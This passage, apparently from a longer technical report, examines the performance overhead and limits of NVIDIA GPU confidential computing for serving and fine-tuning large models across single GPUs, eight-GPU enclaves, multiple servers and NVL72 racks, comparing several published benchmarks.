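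The first studies of Hopper GPUs attributed the slowdown mainly to data transfers. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Yin and co-authors, 2024) identified traffic between the CPU and GPU as the bottleneck and found the GPU's internal computation unaffected. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 that switched between three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, loading whichever one the waiting requests needed. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher without confidential computing (CC) mode, which means that CC mode reduced it by 31 to 41%.

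Almost all of that loss came from loading the models. Once a model was in GPU memory, it processed requests at the same rate in both modes, so it was reasonable at the time to conclude that a model kept there would run at nearly full speed. But Martínez Ibarra and colleagues used a simple Python server that handled one batch after another. If the server didn't overlap its steps, the test couldn't show any slowdown caused by CC mode preventing overlap.

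### What outside teams measured

Two other teams measured the total slowdown on an H100 with a single model in memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in vLLM on matching confidential and ordinary machines rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The team worked at ETH Zurich with hardware and support from Intel, which makes CPUs for enclaves. CC mode reduced throughput by 4.4 to 7.5%, and the loss shrank as the number of requests or the length of the prompts increased. The team attributes the loss to launches and PCIe transfers.

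Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found a much larger loss in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They work at Anonym, a part of Mozilla, which doesn't sell this hardware. At a fixed request rate, Mistral-7B lost 15.0% of its throughput and Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 17.5%. The paper reports these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower result. The first token also took 22 to 28% longer to arrive. The Qwen server's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests in CC mode, compared with about 40 in ordinary mode.

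Wang and colleagues used the same type of Google Cloud machine as the Gemini pilot. They don't name their serving software, and Google's may well be better suited to CC mode. But their measurement is the closest independent one, and it is at least three times the 5% that the pilot's team cited.

It isn't clear why the two H100 studies differ so much. They used different clouds, CPUs, models and loads, and Wang and colleagues did no profiling that could identify a cause. The results for one GPU, all as throughput lost, are as follows:

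| GPU | Model and serving program | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama 2 7B, vLLM | 4.4–7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, program not named | 15.0% and 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| H200 | Qwen3.6-27B, vLLM | 11% | Yin and Wang |
| B200 | Qwen3-8B, unpatched SGLang | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Nemotron-3-Super-120B, SGLang without overlap | 1.7–2.8% | Asad and Grunseid |
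| B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | Under 1% in the main test, 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | Gemma 4 31B, vLLM | 22% with short prompts and answers, 11% with long ones | Verma and Drean |
| B300 | Four Qwen and Gemma models, vLLM | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |

This spread depends more on the serving program than on the GPU. Verma and Drean also tried TensorRT-LLM and a version of SGLang that NVIDIA had adapted, and the extra time per token fell to as little as 1%. The slowdown also depends on the amount of computation in each step. On a single H200, they measured a throughput loss of 8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 1% for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

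For the same reason, faster GPUs can lose a larger share of their throughput. Yin and Wang ran the same workload on an RTX Pro 6000, a cheaper and slower Blackwell card, and on a B300. The RTX Pro 6000 lost about 10% of its throughput and the B300 about 26%. The B300 finishes its calculations sooner, but its exchanges with the CPU take just as long. The loss will grow with future GPUs unless the software or the link also improves.

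Some common ways of speeding up a model also increase the overhead of confidential computing. In speculative decoding, the serving program guesses several tokens ahead and has the model check them all at once. This produces text faster but requires more exchanges between CPU and GPU for each token. On a single Blackwell GPU, Verma and Drean measured an overhead of about 70% with speculative decoding, compared with 21–26% without it, apparently in extra time per token.

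NVIDIA advertises that CC mode retains up to 98% of normal performance. In its published results for a patched SGLang on a B300 server, throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5%, and it stayed at 98% of normal or higher in only two of the fourteen settings. The model in that test has 397 billion parameters and doesn't fit on one B300, so these losses also include the overhead of exchanging data between GPUs.

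## Can a model spread over eight GPUs run in an enclave?

Eight GPUs can share one enclave on both Hopper and Blackwell servers, and models with hundreds of billions of parameters have run this way. Published figures for throughput loss range from nothing measurable to more than half. Most of this variation seems to come from the serving software and how engineers divide the model among the GPUs.

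The usual way to divide a large model is tensor parallelism, in which each GPU holds a slice of every layer. Each GPU computes only part of a layer's output, so the GPUs have to add up their parts before any of them can continue. This exchange is called an all-reduce. Verma and Drean count two per layer, so a model with 60 layers needs 120 for every decode step. The data travels over NVLink, through switch chips that connect the GPUs. NVIDIA has protected this traffic in two ways.

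### Trusted switches or encrypted links

On Hopper, Protected PCIe places all eight GPUs and the server's four switches inside one enclave. Nobody else can use the switches, so NVIDIA leaves the NVLink traffic in plaintext. When it announced the mode, NVIDIA said it had removed the encryption to improve performance. It also extended attestation to cover the switches. The host's software can't access the links, but someone with physical access who managed to tap them would still see the GPUs' partial results unencrypted.

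Blackwell GPUs encrypt what they send over NVLink. The switches carry only ciphertext, so they can be outside the enclave, and several enclaves can share them. Fabric Manager, a program on the host, divides the GPUs into partitions before the virtual machines start. Yin and Wang tested this mode on a B300 server, which has two switches, and believe their measurements of it are the first made public. Two GPUs in one enclave exchanged data at 510 GB/s, and separate enclaves ran side by side on the same server. *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a summary by their company, Phala, reports that a four-GPU enclave also worked.

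Attestation doesn't yet cover Fabric Manager. Yin and Wang point out that a customer can check the state of the GPUs but can't verify which version of Fabric Manager the host runs or how it has programmed the switches. Encryption should keep misrouted data unreadable, but the host could probably still observe how much data the GPUs exchange and when. Researchers in the 2024 GPT-2 trial worried that such timing could reveal proprietary details of a model.

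### When eight-GPU enclaves became usable

Protected PCIe came first. NVIDIA's June 2024 release notes listed its limitations (NVIDIA, 2024), and it later became generally available with CUDA 12.8. *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) added multi-GPU instructions on 25 February 2025, according to its version history.

In August 2025, NVIDIA published two conflicting accounts of how many Blackwell GPUs an enclave can include. Nertney and Mandakolathur described enclaves of up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink as currently supported. In its release notes, NVIDIA (2025) allowed only one GPU per enclave and called the limit temporary.

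The release notes were probably the better guide to the available software. A user reported in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, an undated thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, that NVLink didn't appear in an eight-GPU enclave. Someone replied that the feature would come to B200s in "an upcoming release", and a later post confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with driver version 590. Nertney updated the deployment guide for Blackwell on 7 January 2026. The two groups that benchmarked eight-GPU Blackwell enclaves in June both used driver 595.71.05, which came out on 28 April according to NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026).

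The two designs also differ in how many GPUs an enclave can have:

| GPU | GPUs per enclave | Traffic between GPUs | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | One or eight | Plaintext | Inside the enclave |
| B200 | One or eight, and probably two or four | Encrypted | Outside the enclave |
| B300 | One, two, four or eight | Encrypted | Outside the enclave |
| RTX Pro 6000 | One | No NVLink | None |

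A researcher whose model needs two H100s therefore has to take a whole air-cooled server with eight GPUs. On a B300 server, the operator could give that researcher two GPUs and rent out the rest. A model that needs five GPUs takes up all eight on either server.

### What NVIDIA rules out

NVIDIA presents CC mode as something that existing programs can use without changes, but the August 2025 release notes contain several pages of exceptions. These are the ones most likely to affect a model split across GPUs:

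| Function | What programs use it for | Ruled out for |
|---|---|---|
| Communication libraries other than NVIDIA's NCCL | Collective operations | Protected PCIe |
| CUDA interprocess communication | Sharing GPU memory between programs | Protected PCIe |
| Direct copies between GPUs over PCIe | Exchanging data without NVLink | Protected PCIe |
| Multicast | Letting the switches combine results | Protected PCIe |
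| Synchronising a kernel across several GPUs | Keeping a joint calculation in step | Protected PCIe |
| GPUDirect RDMA | Letting a network card access GPU memory directly | All enclaves |
| Registering existing CPU memory | Faster transfers to the GPU | All enclaves |
| Multi-Process Service | Sharing one GPU among several programs | All enclaves |
| CUDA's compatibility modes | Combining different versions of CUDA and the driver | All enclaves |

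The notes predate multi-GPU enclaves on Blackwell, and at least one of the Protected PCIe restrictions doesn't seem to apply there. On eight B200s in CC mode, Asad and Grunseid successfully ran an all-reduce that relies on CUDA interprocess communication. Code that runs on one generation can therefore fail on the other.

Long jobs also risk crashing under Protected PCIe. Each encrypted CPU-GPU channel has a message counter that can't repeat a value with the same key, and NVIDIA warns that the application will crash if the values run out. Protected PCIe can't replace the key while the virtual machine is running, so the operator has to restart the virtual machine before that happens. In the same release, enclaves with a single Blackwell GPU couldn't replace their keys either. NVIDIA doesn't say in the release notes how long a job could run before using up the values.

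### Losing the switch's help

Without multicast, the GPUs perform an all-reduce by passing partial results around a ring or tree and doing the additions themselves. With multicast, each GPU sends its data once to the switch, which adds everything up and returns the total. This reduces traffic on the links and frees the GPUs for other work.

A switch can only add numbers it can read, and on Blackwell it receives ciphertext, so CC mode disables multicast. Verma and Drean expect the loss of multicast to be harder to fix than slow kernel launches because it follows from the design. The loss affects tensor parallelism most, since tensor parallelism depends on all-reduces. It matters little for exchanges in which each GPU sends different data to each of the others.

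Losing multicast also affects software that barely needs it. Serving programs often fuse an all-reduce with the calculation that follows it into a single kernel. Some of these kernels request multicast memory at startup and won't run without it, so the program falls back to slower, separate operations. NVIDIA has patched one such kernel in SGLang to use ordinary shared GPU memory instead.

It isn't clear whether Hopper keeps multicast. Verma and Drean say it does, because its switches are inside the enclave, and they cite this as one reason eight Hopper GPUs lose less speed than eight Blackwell GPUs. But NVIDIA's notes list six multicast functions as unsupported in Protected PCIe. Verma and Drean used a newer driver, which may have lifted the restriction, but they don't report testing multicast itself.

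The most alarming published figure also involves multicast. The AI-generated gentic.news article *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported* attributes a 61% slowdown of Qwen3.5-397B on SGLang to the lack of multicast. It cites a GitHub ticket from the cloud company Verda, by way of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, but doesn't give the ticket number or test settings, or say whether 61% refers to throughput or time.

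The article is too pessimistic in concluding that no patch can fix the problem. NVIDIA's patched SGLang lost at most 7.5% of its throughput on a model of the same size, and Asad and Grunseid lost at most 11.1% on Qwen3.5-397B itself. They also cite developers who measured penalties of 40 to 87% on other models when the serving program had no worker thread for copying tokens back to the CPU. The lack of such a thread could also explain much of Verda's 61% loss. These results show that software can avoid a loss of that size, but not that anyone has resolved the ticket or repeated Verda's test with the patches.

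### How much the links slow down

Asad and Grunseid directly measured the bandwidth of the links between four B200s. In CC mode, transfers by the GPUs' copy engines lost 11 to 12%, and transfers by the processors that run kernels lost about 18%.

Asad and Grunseid's table of these results mistakenly lists "-10%" for both of the NCCL collective operations they tested. The all-reduce fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, a loss of 16%. The all-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to every other, fell from 149 to 130 GB/s, a loss of 13%. They argue from the 10% figure that collectives hide part of the encryption's overhead, but in their own measurements the collectives lose more than the copy engines do. The all-reduce may have lost more than the all-to-all because only the all-reduce benefits from multicast, although Asad and Grunseid attribute both losses to encryption.

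CC mode slows small messages much more. A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds with CC mode and 3.7 without it. Verma and Drean found a similar delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on B300s and 9 to 13 on H200s. NVLink isn't encrypted on H200s, so encryption can't be the main cause. They attribute the delay to work that NVIDIA's closed firmware does before each exchange.

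### Why the way of splitting a model matters

Engineers can also divide a model in ways that need fewer all-reduces. In data parallelism, each GPU handles different requests with its own copy of the model, or of part of it. Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few for each token. Each GPU holds some of the experts, and the system sends each token to the GPUs that hold the experts it uses. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers, so data crosses a link only between one run and the next.

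Asad and Grunseid conclude that tensor parallelism pays the most in CC mode and that the other methods cost almost nothing. They didn't report a test of pipeline parallelism. For the others, their main evidence is a pair of experiments with 32 simultaneous requests, answers of 256 tokens and increasingly long prompts. The first used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, and split its attention layers across pairs of GPUs by tensor parallelism. The second used Qwen3.5-397B with data parallelism for attention and expert parallelism for the rest. The table gives the throughput lost:

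| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.7, tensor-parallel attention | Qwen3.5-397B, no tensor parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 1.9% |

The first column fits how the two phases of serving use the links. During prefill, each all-reduce covers every token of the prompt at once, which leaves a lot of data to encrypt. During decode, it covers one token per request, and the GPU spends most of its time reading weights from memory anyway. Because the answers stayed the same length, longer prompts made prefill a larger part of the job. In the second experiment, longer prompts also meant more computation, but the attention layers had no all-reduce to grow with it, so the fixed delays mattered less.

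The two experiments differed in more than the method of splitting, although Asad and Grunseid say that was the only difference. The models and their numerical precision also differed, and MiniMax ran on four GPUs while Qwen ran on eight. Qwen uses 17 billion parameters for each token, compared with MiniMax's 6 billion, so it does more computation to offset any fixed delay. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the contrast is due to tensor parallelism alone.

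In another test, they found no measurable loss when running MiniMax-M2.7 with tensor parallelism across eight B200s, handling 16 requests at a time with prompts of 32,768 tokens and answers of 2,048. This suggests that long prompts don't always cause large losses with tensor parallelism. The longer answers probably explain much of the difference, because they made prefill a smaller part of the job. The test also used different software settings and was run only once.

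A separate test varied only the length of the answers. With prompts of 1,024 tokens and 32 requests, the eight-GPU server lost 14.4% of its throughput when answers were 256 tokens long, 10.1% at 512 tokens, 7.0% at 1,024 and 1.1% at 2,048. This is unfavourable for research, where scoring a multiple-choice question may need only one token of output and reading activations from a set of texts may need none. Such jobs would consist almost entirely of prefill, so a loss of about 14% is a better starting estimate for them than the low figures for long answers.

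Both groups found that splitting a model across fewer GPUs reduced the overhead. With answers of 2,048 tokens, Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. The four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens as the eight, so an operator with eight GPUs could nearly double the output by running a separate copy of the model on each set of four. Verma and Drean tested Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. When serving one request, it reached 59% of normal throughput on four GPUs and 46% on eight. At 128 requests, it reached 73% and 68%.

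The largest models may not fit on four GPUs. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1,000 GB, more than the 732 GB of memory on four B200s, although they would fit at half a byte each.

### Three per cent or 118?

The two published studies of eight Blackwell GPUs seem to contradict each other. Asad and Grunseid put the overhead at about 3%, while Verma and Drean report 49 to 118%. Nearly everything about the tests was different:

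| | Asad and Grunseid | Verma and Drean |
|---|---|---|
| Model | MiniMax-M2.7 | Kimi K2.6 |
| GPUs | Eight B200s | Eight B300s |
| Serving program | SGLang with fixes for CC mode | Standard vLLM |
| Load | 32 requests, medium prompts and long answers | 1 to 32 requests, short or long prompts |
| Published measure | Throughput lost | Time added per token |
| Published result | About 3% | 49–118% |
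| Result as throughput lost | About 3% | 30–48% |

The choice of measure exaggerates the gap, but throughput also fell in the same tests. Verma and Drean report that 52% of it remained in the worst case and 70% in the best. The worst case may be slightly lower, because another of their tables gives 46% for a single request, which matches the 118% increase in time per token.

Load doesn't explain the gap either. Asad and Grunseid found no loss at one or eight requests, but the loss rose to 5.4% at 64 requests and stayed there. Verma and Drean found the largest loss at one request and smaller losses as load increased, so the studies disagree most when the server is nearly idle.

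These opposite patterns suggest that software is the main reason. Standard vLLM incurs delays at every decode step however many requests it handles, so the delays matter most when each step does little work. The fixes to SGLang remove most of these delays. The remaining overhead comes from moving data between GPUs and is noticeable only when there is a lot of data to move. Verma and Drean say that an overhead as low as the 1% they measured with TensorRT-LLM is possible even with larger models.

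The same comparison suggests that the delay per exchange may matter less in practice. At 10 to 15 microseconds each, 120 all-reduces would add 1.2 to 1.8 milliseconds to every decode step. Asad and Grunseid's server took only 5.8 milliseconds per token for a single request without CC mode, so a delay of that size would have been obvious. Their server must have avoided most of it, perhaps because it used its own all-reduce kernel instead of NCCL's.

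Nobody has published full results from running the same model with both serving programs on the same eight-GPU server, so the exact contribution of the software is unknown. The 3% is also a best case. It comes from two sets of five runs by Asad and Grunseid, which gave 2.8% and 3.6%, but most of their other eight-GPU results come from single runs that can be off by about two percentage points. For saturated servers, Verma and Drean suggest planning for an overhead of about 14% on Hopper and 25 to 30% on Blackwell, but they don't say whether they mean time or throughput. The higher figures are probably a better guide for anyone using unmodified software.

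### Slower launches in larger enclaves

CC mode also delays kernel launches more in a multi-GPU Blackwell enclave than in a single-GPU one, even though each launch involves only the CPU and one GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that it added about 31 microseconds per launch with eight GPUs and 12 with one. They kept the GPU's clock speed fixed during the test, so the difference wasn't caused by a GPU still speeding up from idle.

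They conclude that the delay grows with the size of the enclave, but they tested only two sizes. Verma and Drean found that on B300s, the overhead roughly doubled between one GPU and two, when the system switches to its multi-GPU mode. They can't explain the jump, which didn't appear on Hopper, but they expect it can be fixed.

Until then, the problem mainly affects people who can't use CUDA graphs. In eager mode, the 181 launches in Asad and Grunseid's synthetic model would add at least 5.6 milliseconds to a step that takes 2.6 milliseconds without CC mode. Mixture-of-experts models spread over several GPUs need even more launches, so researchers who attach Python hooks to such a model would face a larger penalty than tests on a single GPU suggest.

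## What happens when one server is not enough?

An enclave of Blackwell GPUs cannot extend beyond one server, so a larger job has to run in several enclaves that exchange data over a network. CC mode blocks the fastest way to exchange that data because it prevents the network card from accessing GPU memory.

Full fine-tuning of the largest models is the job most likely to need more than eight GPUs, since it stores gradients and optimiser state as well as the weights. Serving a very large model can also require more than one server when prompts are long, because the model keeps a cache of intermediate results for every token it has processed. Operators may also split serving between two groups of GPUs for efficiency. The first group does the prefill and sends its cache to the second, which does the decode.

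Many large research jobs don't need servers to communicate with each other. Scoring a million prompts takes a lot of GPU time, but if the model fits on one server, each server can run its own copy on a share of the prompts. The same goes for collecting activations from a large body of text. Because the enclaves never exchange anything, the overhead per server stays the same as more servers are added.

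### The detour through the CPUs

In an ordinary cluster, one server's network card reads data directly from GPU memory, and another server's card writes it directly into the memory of a GPU there. This is called GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access). The CPUs set up the transfer but never handle the data.

CC mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA completely. The network card is outside the enclave, so a host that controlled a card with access to GPU memory could use it to copy the weights. Asad and Grunseid describe the remaining route as GPU to CPU to CPU to GPU. Filled in with what is known about bounce buffers, it goes like this:

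1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and writes it to a bounce buffer in shared CPU memory.
2. The CPU decrypts it into the virtual machine's private memory.
3. The CPU encrypts it again, with a key that the other enclave also holds, and puts it in a shared buffer for the network card.
4. The card sends the encrypted data to the other server, where another card writes it to a shared buffer.
5. The receiving CPU decrypts it into its own virtual machine's private memory.
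6. That CPU encrypts it for the GPU and puts it in a bounce buffer.
7. The receiving GPU fetches the data and decrypts it.

The data therefore passes through six places in CPU memory, compared with none in an ordinary cluster. It goes through three rounds of encryption and decryption, and the CPUs perform four of those six operations. The first server can't forward the data as its GPU encrypted it in step 1, because each GPU shares its keys only with the driver in its own virtual machine.

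Steps 3 and 5 assume that the enclaves encrypt their own network traffic, which CC mode doesn't do for them. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes Confidential Containers, a way of running enclaves under Kubernetes, the standard software for managing programs across many servers. This design leaves network security outside the enclave to others. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, encrypts its backbone traffic with a standard called MACsec. But MACsec normally decrypts data at each device along the way, so it protects against someone tapping a cable but not against the company that runs the network.

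The two enclaves also have to check each other's attestation before they agree on a key. Otherwise, the host could replace the second enclave with an ordinary machine and read the data. Even with everything set up correctly, timing leaks are a greater risk between servers than within one, because the traffic crosses equipment the host can easily monitor.

### How slow would the detour be?

Asad and Grunseid measured only a single server, but their figures allow rough estimates for more than one. The encrypted link between a CPU and a GPU carried about 10 GB/s in large transfers. A 400-gigabit-per-second network card, common in GPU servers, can carry 50 GB/s. The encrypted link would therefore limit transfers between servers before the network did.

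It could be worse than that. Elsewhere in the same paper, Asad and Grunseid report that transfers to the GPU run at 3.5 GB/s with CC mode and 51.6 GB/s without it. They don't explain why the 3.5 GB/s figure is so much lower than their 10 GB/s. One possible reason is that pinned memory is slow in CC mode.

In split serving, if a long prompt leaves a 10 GB cache on one GPU, sending it to another server would take about 0.2 seconds at 50 GB/s, 1 second at 10 GB/s and 2.9 seconds at 3.5 GB/s. These times assume that the cache is sent in pieces, with earlier pieces arriving at the second GPU while later ones are still leaving the first. Spreading the cache over eight GPUs would shorten the transfer, because each GPU has its own encrypted channel to the CPU.

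The size of the pieces matters even more. Asad and Grunseid measured 9.64 GB/s when they moved data in 64 MB pieces, but only 1.86 GB/s with 64 KB pieces and 0.13 GB/s with 4 KB pieces, because each transfer has a fixed set-up time of 3 to 6 microseconds. At 0.13 GB/s, moving the 10 GB cache would take 77 seconds. Serving programs usually store the cache in many small blocks, so they would have to pack these together before sending them. A researcher can also avoid the problem by doing prefill and decode on the same GPUs, though this is somewhat less efficient.

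A model that is too large for one server is harder to accommodate, and much depends on how engineers divide it. If two servers each hold half the layers of a model that represents each token as 8,192 two-byte numbers, each decode step for 64 simultaneous requests sends about 1 MB from the first server to the second. At the 7.2 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured for transfers of this size, the data takes about 0.15 milliseconds to leave one GPU and another 0.15 to enter the next. Their eight-GPU server took about 15 milliseconds per step at the same load without CC mode, so an extra 0.3 milliseconds would hardly matter.

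Tensor parallelism across the two servers would require a similar exchange twice in every layer. For a model with 60 layers, that would add 36 milliseconds to the step, which is more than twice the step's original length. Dividing the traffic among several GPUs would reduce this delay. Engineers generally avoid tensor parallelism across servers because even an ordinary network is much slower than NVLink. CC mode makes it an even worse choice, so pipeline parallelism looks like the most practical way to serve a model from two enclaves.

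In fine-tuning, the servers must combine their gradients at every step. If two servers each hold a full copy of a 41-billion-parameter model, they have about 82 GB of gradients to combine at two bytes per parameter, or about 10 GB for each of the eight GPUs in a server. Each GPU's share takes about 1 second to transfer at 10 GB/s and 0.2 seconds at 50 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid trained a model of this size on one server without CC mode, and each step took about 14 seconds. The slower transfer would therefore add about 6% to the time per step, on top of the overhead within each server.

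But a model of that size can be trained on one server, as they showed. If a model needs two servers, its weights or layers also have to be split between them, so the servers exchange more than gradients.

These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the CPUs encrypt network traffic as fast as it arrives, that all eight channels reach full speed at once, and that the stages overlap. CC mode already forces many copies within a single server to wait for each other, so software would probably need further changes to come close to these estimates.

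### Letting the network card into the enclave

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a standard for admitting outside devices to the enclave, could make the detour unnecessary. The virtual machine first verifies that the device is trustworthy, and the device may then read and write the machine's private memory directly. A companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), uses circuits at both ends of a PCIe link to encrypt everything that passes between them. This protects against someone physically tapping the link, and the CPU no longer has to do the encryption.

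According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, both the GPU and the CPU have to support these standards. Any PCIe switch between them must be able to pass the encrypted traffic through. A job on several servers also needs a network card that supports the standards. Asad and Grunseid expect that if an enclave could include both the GPU and the network card, GPUDirect RDMA would work inside it and pinned memory would be fast again.

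According to a June 2026 paper, the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the system tested. That system had B200s and an Intel Xeon 6767P, and it ran Linux kernel 7.0.9 with an NVIDIA driver released that April, so outdated software is an unlikely explanation.

TDISP needs support from other parts besides the GPU, so marketing about GPUs can make it sound closer to ready than it is. Supermicro's *Secure AI*, a server manufacturer's page about B300 and GB300 systems, advertises "the industry's first TEE-I/O capable GPUs", meaning GPUs that can join an enclave through TDISP. Supermicro also credits this capability with keeping NVLink traffic encrypted, but NVLink encryption is a separate feature that worked without TDISP in Asad and Grunseid's tests.

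TDISP would protect data only between the card and the virtual machine, so something would still have to encrypt the data before it leaves the server. The card could do this in hardware, which would remove all four encryption operations from the CPUs. But the card would then handle unencrypted data, so a developer would also have to trust its firmware and check its attestation.

### Replacing the network with a rack

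Another way to avoid the network card is to connect more GPUs over NVLink. NVIDIA's NVL72 systems put 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack, with all the GPUs on a single NVLink network. A job that would need up to nine ordinary servers can then exchange data without GPUDirect RDMA.

In January 2026, NVIDIA announced confidential computing for a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. VentureBeat called it the first rack-scale platform to offer this across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported at the time that partners would start to offer the platform in the second half of the year. The platform's chips have been in full production since at least March (NVIDIA, 2026), but that doesn't establish that customers can already run a 72-GPU enclave.

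NVIDIA's product page describes the rack as a single security domain that includes the GPUs, the CPUs and the connections between them. NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" and credits this to NVLink and to NVLink-C2C, its direct connection between CPU and GPU. If C2C carries encrypted data at close to full speed, it would remove the 10 GB/s limit that is a major problem on Blackwell servers. However, the page includes no measurements for Rubin, and its figure of up to 98% of normal performance comes from NVIDIA's tests of Blackwell hardware.

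A test of the rack should check for two problems known from smaller enclaves. One is the loss of multicast on Blackwell. NVIDIA's description of Rubin seems to put the switches inside the security domain, as on Hopper, but doesn't make clear whether the switches can read and sum the data. The other is the delay for each kernel launch, which was longer with eight GPUs than with one. A further increase at 72 GPUs would slow down researchers who have to run in eager mode.

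The names of the new systems are also easy to confuse. HGX Rubin NVL8 uses the same generation of GPU as the rack but has only eight of them, so it doesn't help with jobs too large for one server. CoreWeave expects to offer the NVL8 in the last quarter of 2026 and "intends" to support confidential computing on it, starting with selected machines.

### Confidential Bare Metal

In October 2026, NVIDIA extended confidential computing support to an older rack, the Grace Blackwell NVL72, and to the HGX Rubin NVL8 and DGX Rubin NVL8, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The Chinese news report says that on 21 October the company also launched Confidential Bare Metal, a mode in which the customer rents a whole physical machine instead of a virtual one. NVIDIA's product page confirms that the mode exists, but names only the generations of GPU and refers customers to a separate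 list of supported systems.

The new mode may have made support for Grace Blackwell possible. Nertney and Mandakolathur specified a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's equivalent for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Grace, NVIDIA's Arm-based CPU, has neither, but a customer who rents the whole machine doesn't need a confidential virtual machine to keep out other tenants or a hypervisor. Supermicro does advertise confidential virtual machines on its GB300 NVL72, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 requirement, and a buyer would want to see this feature demonstrated.

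Something else then has to prevent the cloud company's staff from accessing data in the CPU's memory. Sina mentions hardware isolation, attestation and access controls, but neither its report nor NVIDIA's product page explains how they work on the CPU side. This is probably the most important missing detail for a developer worried about people with physical access to the server.

This is how far each of the larger systems had got by late October 2026, with the eight-GPU Blackwell servers for comparison:

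| System | GPUs on one NVLink network | Availability with confidential computing | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGX B200 and B300 | 8 | In use | Tests by NVIDIA and by several companies that sell or promote confidential services |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72 | 72 | Support announced in October; Google Cloud is extending it to its GB300 machines | No figures in the announcement |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Announced in January, with partner availability due in the second half of the year | NVIDIA's promise of near-unencrypted speed |
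| HGX Rubin NVL8 | 8 | Support announced in October; CoreWeave plans to offer it | No figures in the announcement |

Confidential Bare Metal also gives the customer more to secure. NVIDIA says that model owners "operate and verify the environment themselves", and Sina reports that they manage their own software stack. This presumably makes them responsible for the entire operating system, including every driver and background service. A flaw in any of these could expose the weights, and the extra software adds to what someone has to review and measure.

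NVIDIA designed the mode for a developer who wants to run a model on someone else's hardware without trusting the owner. Outside research adds a third party, the researcher, who also has secrets to protect. If the developer operates the machine, it controls the operating system that handles the researcher's test questions. If the researcher operates it, the developer has to load its weights onto a machine that an outsider controls. Either arrangement could work if attestation covered the complete operating system and both sides had inspected it, but they would then have to agree on far more code than a single evaluation script.

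## How much slower are training and fine-tuning?

On a single eight-GPU server, training takes 11 to 48% longer in CC mode, depending on the training method, the number format and the software. Two companies published these measurements in June 2026. The largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of the largest models.

Outside researchers fine-tune a model mainly to check whether abilities that its developer tried to remove come back. They also train probes and adapters, which leave the model's own weights unchanged. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to recognise something, such as lying, from the model's activations. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. Fitting a probe takes very little computation, so most of its overhead comes from running the model and reading out the activations.

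### Where a training step meets encryption

A training run repeats the same step many times. In an eight-GPU Blackwell enclave, one step goes like this:

1. The CPU sends a batch of text to the GPUs over the encrypted PCIe link. Text is compact, so this is quick.
2. In the forward pass, the GPUs run the batch through the model and compute how wrong its predictions were. The CPU sends a launch command across the encrypted link for each kernel. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs also exchange partial results over encrypted NVLink in every layer.
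3. In the backward pass, the GPUs trace the error back through the layers to work out how each weight should change. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass and needs further launches and exchanges.
4. If the GPUs worked on different parts of the batch, they combine their gradients over NVLink.
5. The optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into new weights, updates the model in GPU memory. Apart from launches, little has to cross a link.

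Every so often, the program also saves the weights to disk, which moves a lot of data over PCIe.

The overhead of training is larger than the 1 to 3% that Asad and Grunseid achieved with well-configured serving software, even though training avoids the worst problem of serving, where a scheduler has to wait for each new token before it can continue. Each training step also contains a lot of arithmetic, which should make fixed delays a smaller share of its running time.

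### Why the cheaper method loses more

Verma and Drean compared full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes them and trains an adapter. The adapter consists of two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to a weight matrix W to give W + BA. For a W with 8,192 rows and columns and an adapter of width 16, W has 67 million numbers and the adapter has about 262,000, or 0.4% as many.

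They used NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel software and ran each job once with CC mode and once without:

| Model and GPUs | Method | Throughput lost | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200s | Full fine-tuning | 18.0% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200s | LoRA | 32.3% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s | Full fine-tuning | 21.0% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s | LoRA | 29.7% | 42% |

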